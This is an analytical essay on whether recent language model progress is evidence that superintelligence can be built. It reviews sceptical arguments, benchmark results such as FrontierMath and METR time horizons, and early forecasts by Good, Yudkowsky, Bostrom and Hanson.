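Some evidence suggests that the two sides disagree little about present facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared them in pairs. Opponents rarely disagreed about current facts. One pair was Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence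 permanently. They agreed on the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

This suggests that another impressive language model will not settle the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy. It does not show that either man ignores evidence, because people with different assumptions about causes can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same facts. But the guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and the two men disagree more about speed and danger than about whether machines can eventually surpass people.

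### Shifting definitions

Another charge is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with broad human-level ability, is what Lakatos called a degenerating programme, because enthusiasts keep changing the definition to suit the systems they have and predict nothing new. Before 2020, critics say, many people understood AGI as matching humans across intellectual tasks, and treated Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as the standard. In their account, when language models began to pass informal versions of the test, people decided that it had never been enough. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on performance. By 2026 four academics were arguing in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, under a definition that does not require a body or autonomy.

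OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is sometimes listed among these shifts, but OpenAI published it in 2018, before GPT-3. Another of the shifts, rejecting Turing's test, makes AGI harder to reach, and sceptics have rejected the test as readily as enthusiasts. Replacing a poor test is also reasonable if people use the new one to make predictions before the results come in.

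Anyone who says that AGI has arrived should answer this charge, but it does little to weaken the feasibility premise. Good's definition required abilities far beyond any human's, and the definition of superintelligence has stayed close to it, so dropping physical abilities from the requirements would not make a chatbot qualify.

The word "superintelligence" is too broad, though. Barnett complains that it covers everything from a somewhat better language model to a computer with the processing power of a planet the size of Jupiter. Someone could therefore treat evidence for the weak end of that range as evidence for the strong end. A system slightly better than the best human experts would satisfy a loose reading of the premise, but it would be little evidence that people can build one that can outwit every government.

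### If language models had stalled in 2021

One way to test whether the premise merely absorbed language models is to ask what people who held the premise would have said about the opposite result. Suppose GPT-3 had been the high point, and in 2021 developers had spent a great deal of money training much larger networks and got nothing better.

The proponents would almost certainly have kept the premise. Yudkowsky had doubted neural networks for years, so he could truthfully have said that he never expected them to work. Others could have repeated Good's reasons, which do not mention networks. The premise had also survived earlier disappointments. Interest in AI and funding for it collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, yet in 2000 Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI with the aim of building a superintelligence. If language models stall in future, Yudkowsky and Soares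 can already point to the passages in their book where they say such models may not be enough.

So the critics are right that a stall would not have changed many minds. Whether this is a fault depends on how little it would have changed them. Let H be the premise and E the progress that actually happened. By the rules of probability,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

A person's confidence before the result is therefore an average of what it would be after progress and what it would be after a stall, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If a stall would have left her confidence unchanged, progress must leave it unchanged too. So a proponent who would have been just as confident after a stall cannot count GPT-4 as evidence for her view.

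A proponent who would have been slightly less confident without this progress is in a much better position to claim it as confirmation. Suppose she was 80 per cent sure of the premise in 2015, and take the earlier invented figures of a 10 per cent chance of broadly competent machines by 2025 if the premise is true and 1 per cent if it is false. Her confidence should fall to about 78 per cent if no such machines exist by 2025 and rise to about 98 per cent if they do.

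Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks make it harder for him to claim such a large rise in confidence in the premise. If he thought networks would probably fail even if superintelligence could be built, their failure would have been little evidence against the premise. Their success is strong evidence for it only if they would have been even less likely, by a wide margin, to succeed if the premise were false.

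A stall in language model progress would have weakened claims about when and how superintelligence will be built much more than the claim that it can be built. A prediction made in 2020 that scaled networks would reach superintelligence within ten years would have looked very doubtful by 2025, and the case for urgent government action would have been much weaker.

The same equation applies to the critics. Many of them would surely have cited a stall in 2021 as evidence that superintelligence is a fantasy. If so, they cannot now say that the progress is no evidence at all.

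## The case that language models say little about superintelligence

Someone can accept that language models are evidence that machines can match people, but deny that they are evidence that machines can surpass them. Similarly, marathon runners have been getting faster for more than a century, but nobody concludes from this that a runner will eventually finish in half an hour.

A ceiling near the human level needs an explanation, because it would be odd for machines to stop there by chance. Sceptics have suggested that models can't surpass the human text they learn from, that each improvement takes more resources than the last, and that the world limits what any intelligence can achieve. Others doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could exceed us.

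### Learning from human text

A language model learns by predicting what people wrote, so one might expect it to become about as capable as those people. A network that perfectly predicted a mediocre chess player's moves would play only as well as that player. More computing power would help a less accurate network imitate the player more closely, but would not make it the better player.

This argument gives a reason for the ceiling to be near the human level. Yudkowsky has long held that people occupy a narrow band of ability. Slate Star Codex explains his view that, by measures such as the number of neurons, the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. A machine that improved without learning from people would probably pass straight through this band, but one that learned from them might slow down inside it. That would explain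 why language models spent years there when Yudkowsky had expected almost no time.

However, even pure imitation could take a model past most individuals. Nobody has read everything in the training data. People also make different mistakes, so a model that learns from many of them can sometimes do better than a typical person. In forecasting, pooling ordinary people's judgements helps a great deal but still falls short of the best forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives rough scores of 0 for the average person, 25 for a crowd's combined forecast, and 35 for professional superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

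Yudkowsky made a more ambitious reply in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of large prime numbers, each followed by its two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factorise it, which is far harder. Likewise, a chemist who writes up an experiment copies the result from an instrument, but a model that predicts the result has to work out what the experiment would show.

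The training task has no ceiling at the human level, but that does not mean training will take a network above that level. For example, mathematicians know of no efficient way for an ordinary computer to factorise very large numbers. Lists of such numbers with their factors are a tiny part of the training text, so a network that never learns to factorise them can predict the text almost as well. A model may be able to keep improving at prediction for a long time without acquiring any ability that the people who wrote that text lacked.

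Training on checkable problems is a better answer. Developers give a model a mathematics or programming problem, let it make many attempts, check them automatically, and adjust its parameters so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely. This requires no human solutions, so the model can find a method that no person has written down. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game of Go this way in 2017. It played against itself, without studying any human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

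Every game of Go ends with a winner, but nobody can quickly check whether a foreign policy is wise or a research programme deserves ten years of work. If reliance on human data keeps models from surpassing people anywhere, it is probably in fields like these, where human opinion remains the main source of feedback.

### When improvements get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues against the idea that an intelligence explosion will quickly make AI systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The working paper appeared in November 2022, so he did not invent the argument to explain away the models that followed ChatGPT. He called the growth assumptions behind the idea "implausible" in the working paper, then softened this to "undersupported" in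 the version published in 2024.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy discoveries are made first, and those that remain are harder to reach. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry spent far more on research as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. He thinks having AI systems do the research would not solve this, because the problems themselves are harder, whoever works on them.

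Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up a share *p* of a process without limit, but cannot speed up the rest at all, the whole process becomes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. If nine-tenths of the work takes no time, the process runs only ten times faster. AI research depends on slow physical work, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

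He also argues that exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Scaling laws for language models follow a similar pattern. They relate a model's prediction error to the computing power used in training by a power law. If the exponent is 0.05, about what OpenAI's researchers estimated in 2020, halving the error takes roughly a million times as much computing power.

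Linear gains can still be large, depending on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. A program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds exponentially. Chess programs surpassed the world champion and kept improving under the conditions Thorstad describes. His evidence shows that progress takes a lot of resources, but in chess this did not halt progress near the human level.

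Thorstad's argument is stronger when he warns against extending a trend. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small increase in a designer's ability can lead to a large increase in what the designer builds, and he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person as an example. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. His own example of a trend that broke is world population, whose past growth a 1960 model fitted with a curve that would become infinite in 2026. The growth of language models since 2020 is also a short stretch of a curve, and nobody can infer the rest from it.

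Most of this is an argument about speed, and Thorstad says himself that his reasons do not make the explosion physically impossible. He calculates that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for an explosion. It would be quite fast enough for the feasibility premise. Now add diminishing returns. Suppose that intelligence starts out growing at that rate, but that its growth rate halves each time it quadruples. The thousandfold increase then takes about 177 years. Policymakers would have much more time to prepare, but people would still have built a superintelligence. (The example assumes that one can measure intelligence on such a scale, which Thorstad himself has doubts about.)

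Diminishing returns would threaten the premise only if they stopped progress completely, and did so not far above the human level. Thorstad lists physical constraints that might stop progress at some point, such as overheating circuits and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, but he gives no reason to think they would stop it near the human level.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi (2025) claimed to find diminishing returns in language models themselves. He compared annual spending on AI research and development with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in many subjects. He put spending at 52 billion dollars in 2020 and a projected 250 billion in 2025. The gains fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as the leading models approached full marks.

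The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, which has no such maximum. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. That is hard to reconcile with El Louadi's picture of smooth progress without acceleration. Since then the index has risen by a roughly steady 14 to 16 points a year, while companies have spent more and more. Both Thorstad and someone who thinks steady progress is enough to produce superintelligence would expect this.

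### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI, as they have of other tools, and that its effects will spread over decades. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

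Narayanan gave a recent version of the argument in a keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). No machine will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow until they change the weather completely. He believes that a surprising number of tasks are like weather prediction, and that people are already close to the best possible performance in them. People lose to computers at chess only because they have less calculating power, but Narayanan thinks most tasks are not like chess.

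Where people are not yet at the limit, he thinks they mostly lack knowledge and tools, and that biology has little to do with it. A visitor from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, although our brains are the same as hers. AI is one more tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. He therefore compares AI working alone with people who use AI, and believes the people can stay ahead.

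AI also faces limits outside the computer. A machine might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but testing it can take thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years. Narayanan infers from such limits that an AI that improves itself in a laboratory would not automatically become superintelligent.

This inference depends on how superintelligence is defined. If a superintelligence must be able to cure cancer quickly, clinical trials are an obstacle to building one. But the usual definition requires only intellectual performance far beyond the best human's, and a machine that designed excellent drugs and then waited for the trials would meet it. Slow trials would limit the machine's usefulness and perhaps, as Collier suggested, its danger.

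The weather example is sound, but a few such cases cannot show how many tasks are like it. The arguments for extinction risk involve finding flaws in software, persuading people and doing AI research, and no theorem shows that people are near the limit in any of these. Comparing machines with people who use machines does not help either if the people eventually contribute nothing. For some years after computers overtook the world chess champion, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but today a player who overrides the program's choice of move usually picks a worse one.

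A 2026 reply on LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan partly anticipates this objection by saying that his framework holds only until some break with the past, such as self-improving AI. That is a large exception, because people who worry about superintelligence expect such a break.

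Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions, which is rare in this debate. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

So far the forecasting prediction has held up. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions using the Brier score. This is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The models appeared to beat the human crowd, which models could hardly approach a year earlier, but they did significantly worse than superforecasters. On Astral Codex Ten's rough scale, the best AI forecaster has since reached 30, against 35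 for the professionals.

The gap is small, and some of those numbers are guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also compared forecasters on a single long-range question. Two AI systems gave 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how one read the wording. This agreement doesn't show who is right. If AI systems level off at about the accuracy of the best human forecasters over the next few years, that will be good evidence for a limit that both share. If the systems clearly surpass those forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about forecasting, one of their own examples.

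Their prediction about persuasion looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. The prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest, which giving to charity does not quite amount to, so it has not strictly failed. But AI still did better than experts at something that does not look much like chess.

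### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that AI is climbing a ladder with animals below us and superintelligence above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to combine performance across the vast number of possible goals and environments into one score.

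Suppose a machine scores 10 in mathematics and 2 in practical planning, and a person scores 5 in both. If the two fields count equally, the machine averages 6 and the person 5. If planning counts for 70 per cent, the machine's average falls to 4.4 and the person's stays at 5. Neither weighting is more correct than the other, so there is no fact about which of them is more intelligent overall.

Kevin Kelly had made a similar complaint on his blog The Technium, where he called the expected takeover by a superhuman AI a myth that depends on treating intelligence as a single dimension. But the usual definition of superintelligence does not require a single dimension. A system that scores higher than every person in every field ranks above them all, however one weights the fields. The definition requires this only in practically every field, which leaves a little room for argument about the exceptions.

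Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore also need a prediction. They expect people to keep some advantages over even extremely capable systems, because machines are designed differently from brains. They think we are much more likely to get what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls savant systems, which are far better than people at some things and worse at others. They may well be right about the coming years, but they give no reason why developers could not keep closing the gaps one at a time. Even if some gaps remained, a savant system might be dangerous. One vastly better than people at hacking and persuasion could do great harm despite being bad at manual tasks such as folding a shirt.

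Current models have uneven abilities, which limits what anyone can infer from them. An employer can infer something about a person's other abilities from an exam in one subject. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this may not hold for machines, and that a machine's high score on an IQ test does not show broad ability. Likewise, brilliant mathematics by a language model would be poor evidence that it could run a company.

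Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same rule to sceptics. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but every model tested did substantially worse on problems of this kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such mistakes reveal a blind spot but do not disprove general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not disprove it in people.

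We can also recognise general intelligence without measuring it exactly. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the argument that people clearly have it and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however good the calculator is at sums. A machine far more intelligent than us might be just as clear a case of superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have shown that there is no exact point at which a system becomes superintelligent, but some systems could still be well past any reasonable threshold.

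### Mathematics beyond the training text

Mathematics is a good place to look for machines that exceed the best people, because a proof is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems with answers a computer can check. The hardest, in Tier 4, are research-level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Epoch later corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a revised Tier 4 with 43 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised set. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

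The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't account for most of a rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100. But people had already solved every one of these problems. Astra therefore matched specialists within their own fields, although probably no single mathematician could have done as well across all those fields. A machine could do this well even if machines could never surpass the best human in any field.

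Open problems are a better test of that ceiling, because no model can have read the solution. In his keynote, Narayanan argued that AI is nowhere near matching the great moments of human scientific creativity, but he allowed for possible counterexamples in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. However, some open problems are easier than they sound, since a question can stay open for decades simply because hardly anyone has spent a week on it.

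OpenAI has since made much larger claims. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. Specialists have worked on both subjects for generations, so neglect can't explain why these problems had remained unsolved.

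No journal has refereed the manuscripts, and OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even a Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement follows, so mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement matches the paper's claim. If the major results are correct, a language model has gone beyond the best human work on those problems, and the simple version of the human-data ceiling is false for mathematics. But mathematics is where training on checkable problems should work best, so a sceptic could still expect the ceiling to hold in fields where nobody can check the answers.

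### Research, and tasks measured in hours

El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that in the sixty years since Good's paper nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by a machine, and that people had devised every major advance in the design of models. AI systems have since taken over more of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings that Anthropic's own models made under human supervision. It shows that Claude is saving researchers a great deal of labour, but not that Claude does research better than they could.

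AI agents have done less well in independent tests. AI as Normal Technology describes a test in which researchers give agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that a human team has already solved but not yet published. The agents cannot look up the answer, and the judges have thought about the problem for months. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. The agents failed at judgement, not programming, as one would expect if models improve fastest where a computer can check the work.

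OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, large gains on tests have so far brought little improvement in the work that would let AI improve itself.

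Reliability may be part of the reason. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team counted a system as reliable if, among other things, it gave consistent results, coped with small changes and detected its own failures. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time is much more useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks than if it might fail at any task.

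The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, and METR calls *h* the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may take much more or less time.

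METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent but hardly affects the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

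METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need plenty of tasks that it fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. Evaluators therefore cannot use this measure to tell whether progress has sped up or slowed down since models reached that level.

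Longer tasks would make the measurement work again, but they wouldn't settle whether machines can go far beyond people. METR measures a task's length by timing a person who completes it, so a model with a thousand-hour horizon would be doing work that one skilled person could finish in about six months. To test whether a model can do what no person can, evaluators need problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and a way to recognise a correct answer.

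## What early proponents of the premise expected the route to be

Long before 2020, some of the best-known proponents wrote down how they expected people to build a superintelligence, so anyone can check whether they changed their account to fit language models. I. J. Good expected a large neural network that would learn from experience, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, four decades later, expected researchers to work out how intelligence operates and write it as a program.

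### A neural net before the year 2000

Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He thought they would probably do so with the help of "a very large artificial neural net".

One of his reasons was that the brain does many things at once. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain at each step, but guessed that a machine would still need millions of units working in parallel to recall things as well as a person does. He suggested linking the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers.

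His other reason was that the machine would need great facility with ordinary language, partly so that people could teach it quickly. Engineers who tried to write meanings down in a formal language would first have to solve every problem of semantics. Good thought a neural net might avoid this by learning meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does. Language models have avoided the problem in a similar way, since their developers never had to produce a theory of meaning.

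Good was less accurate about the mechanism. In his proposal, each connection would have one of a fixed set of strengths. A connection that helped to switch a neuron on or off would have a small chance of strengthening by one step, and one that went unused for a while would have a small chance of weakening by one step. Developers of language models instead calculate how each parameter affects the prediction error and adjust them all to reduce it. Good also believed that designers would need to understand more about the brain or about human thought, and he based his design on a theory of how groups of neurons store memories, which has had no obvious influence on language models.

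I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. Language models give this little support. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, doubling the computing power reduces a model's prediction error by only about 3 per cent. Prediction error isn't the same thing as intelligence, but nobody has found that doubling the budget turns a competent model into a superintelligence.

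Good's paper refutes the simplest version of the charge against proponents, that they took up neural networks only after the networks succeeded. But later proponents can't claim much credit for his forecast if they read it and favored a different route.

### A program that rewrites its own code

Yudkowsky favoured a different route, building a seed AI, and in 2006 his institute was raising money for this on its website. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described general intelligence as a complex system of specialised, interdependent processes arranged in five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Someone with this view would expect researchers to design the parts and work out how they fit together, which is very different from training one network to predict text.

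Burden et al. report that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, so it is fairer to judge him by what he wrote later. His fullest account of the route comes from an argument with the economist Robin Hanson that began in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, and a technical report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

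In 2008 Yudkowsky gave a rough estimate that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996. He thought computers were already very fast and researchers didn't know how to use them for thinking. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, while a processor of the time completed two billion steps. A mental process that takes one second in the brain can therefore take only about a hundred sequential steps. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain does so much in parallel mainly to compensate for its slowness, and that a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster of computers could think much faster than a person.

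Good had considered the same difference in speed and decided that a machine would probably need to be highly parallel anyway. His guess has turned out better, since developers train and run language models on very large numbers of chips that each do thousands of calculations at once.

The desktop estimate is hard to test because it is about what the best possible program could do, and nobody knows what that program would look like. A company that fills a warehouse with chips has shown that it doesn't know how to manage with a desktop, but not that a desktop would be too small. But the estimate was also part of a view about how researchers would make progress, and events have tested that view much more directly.

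### Whether he doubted their power or their safety

On 17 November 2008 Yudkowsky published the essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?", about the supposed choice between programs that reason with explicit statements and networks of artificial neurons. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, says its point is that these are just two of many designs. Yudkowsky complained that people kept presenting neural networks as a revolutionary idea when they had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. He added that this alone did not justify any particular conclusion. In the discussion afterwards he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons".

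Some of his defenders say that he doubted the safety of neural networks, not their power. There is good evidence that he doubted their safety. In a chapter on global risks, also from 2008, he objected that users of neural networks cannot tell how the networks reach decisions. He feared that researchers would develop mature and powerful techniques that could produce a dangerous AI but not a safe one. In the November essay, he also praised a robot that ran on a network of about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation. He seems to have liked it because its builders knew exactly how it worked.

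However, other passages from the same period are about how capable neural networks were. He compared a standard artificial network to a voodoo doll, which resembles its victim only on the surface. He mocked the hope that intelligence would emerge from a network because, like the brain, it was large, parallel and complicated. He also suggested that the brain's performance might have nothing to do with the fact that it is made of neurons. These passages would not make sense as warnings that neural networks were about to become dangerously capable.

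Another defence is that he would have kept quiet in public if he had known how powerful the networks could become, to avoid encouraging anyone to build them. A critic replied that he could have published a cryptographic hash of his prediction, which would have revealed nothing at the time but let him prove later that he had made it, and nobody has produced one. He could also have avoided drawing attention to the networks by saying nothing about them, which is easier than ridiculing them.

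The most plausible reading is that he had both doubts. He never said that neural networks could not work, and the defender who put most weight on safety admits that Yudkowsky, like nearly everyone else on LessWrong, was wrong about how soon they would. By 2023 his view of the route had changed a great deal. In a TED talk that year he guessed that AI companies would produce something smarter than humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". (The transformer is the network design behind most language models.)

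Yudkowsky's institute committed itself to seed AI when it raised money to build one, although a MIRI employee has since said that Yudkowsky was always fairly agnostic about the method.

### Bostrom's five paths

Nick Bostrom was more careful not to commit to one route. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He argued that having several paths makes it more likely that people will eventually reach superintelligence, because if one is blocked they can try another.

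Having several paths improves the odds only if they can fail separately. If each of the five has a 20 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If all five would fail for the same reason, it stays at 20 per cent. A limit on intelligence near the human level might be such a reason, though it would have to apply to enhanced people as well as to machines.

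Bostrom's book presents neural networks as one established technique among several and does not single out scaling them as the likely route. Neural networks were already succeeding when he wrote it. Burden et al. date the breakthrough in neural networks to 2012, when better hardware let researchers build networks with many layers, and say that this later made it clearer what advanced AI might look like. Bostrom therefore has little to retract, but he also gets little credit, because progress along one of his five paths is weak evidence about whether he was right to list the others.

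### How a reader scored the debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, in a matter of weeks or hours. Hanson expected many AIs, and the economy around them, to improve together. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century. Neither doubted the feasibility premise, so evidence that one of them was right about foom does not in itself support or undermine the premise.

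In 2023 a LessWrong user searched the 700-page book for predictions that later events had tested. For each one, the user asked who would have been more surprised by the outcome, someone who trusted Hanson or someone who trusted Yudkowsky. This is an informal likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outcome was on each man's view. One man can score better than the other even if the outcome was very unlikely on both views.

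### Cyc and brain emulation

Yudkowsky's clearest win over Hanson was about Cyc, a database of everyday facts that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered by hand. To record that Bob works as an engineer, they would link an entry for Bob to an entry for engineer, and a program would draw conclusions from millions of such links. Hanson found this promising, since he agreed with Lenat that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

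Yudkowsky gave Cyc almost no chance. He proposed testing an AI by replacing every English word in it with a random string of letters and looking at what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but he thought the test would show that it contained no knowledge of the real world. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little knowledge or store it in the wrong format. Language models now do almost everything people hoped Cyc would do, without its database.

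Yudkowsky wanted researchers to understand and design an AI's workings, but he had contempt for Cyc and did not think they could do this by typing in facts. Calling him simply a believer in old-fashioned symbolic AI is therefore also misleading.

The two men also disagreed about whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a human brain in great detail and run a copy on a computer. Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely to come first than hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky thought the opposite. The scorer gave Yudkowsky a small win because AI has advanced quickly while emulation looked as distant in 2023 as in 2008, though both men had been very unsure about dates. Language models, the route that has made the most progress, are not quite either of these, since developers neither copied them from a brain nor wrote their abilities by hand.

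### Whether AIs would share designs and knowledge

Yudkowsky thought the AI systems of 2008 had such different designs that they could hardly exchange anything. He argued that even if two AIs with the same design both saw an apple, each would form its own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He inferred that an AI's improvements to itself would mostly stay with that AI, which would help it pull ahead of the others. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then converge on a standard one, which makes improvements easier to share.

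The scorer called this a clear win for Hanson. Most leading systems now use transformers, so a better way to build a transformer can improve programs for speech, images and text. Yudkowsky had accepted that a new general algorithm might be worth selling to other AIs, but he had expected very few algorithms to spread this way.

Several commenters would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing knowledge, as opposed to designs, because developers usually train a new model from scratch instead of transferring what an old one has learned. Others cited experiments in which researchers averaged the parameters of two networks and got one that combined what both had learned. That seems to work only if both networks began training from the same starting point, which most rival models did not. Hanson was right that designs would converge, but it is much less clear that developers can easily transfer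 knowledge between models.

### Computing power or insight

The scorer thought the most important disagreement was about hardware. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", although he could not rule out a large organisation that used huge amounts of hardware from the start. He pointed out that human brains are only about four times as big as chimpanzees' brains, and thought most of the difference in ability must come from how they work. He also rejected the reasoning of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who had tried to predict AI from the growth of computing power.

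Hanson wrote in 2011 that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously." A year later, the designers of AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, did almost exactly that by using graphics processors to train a much larger network than researchers had managed before. Most later progress has also relied on much more computing power. The scorer concluded that Yudkowsky was "quite wrong" about what may be the central trend in recent AI.

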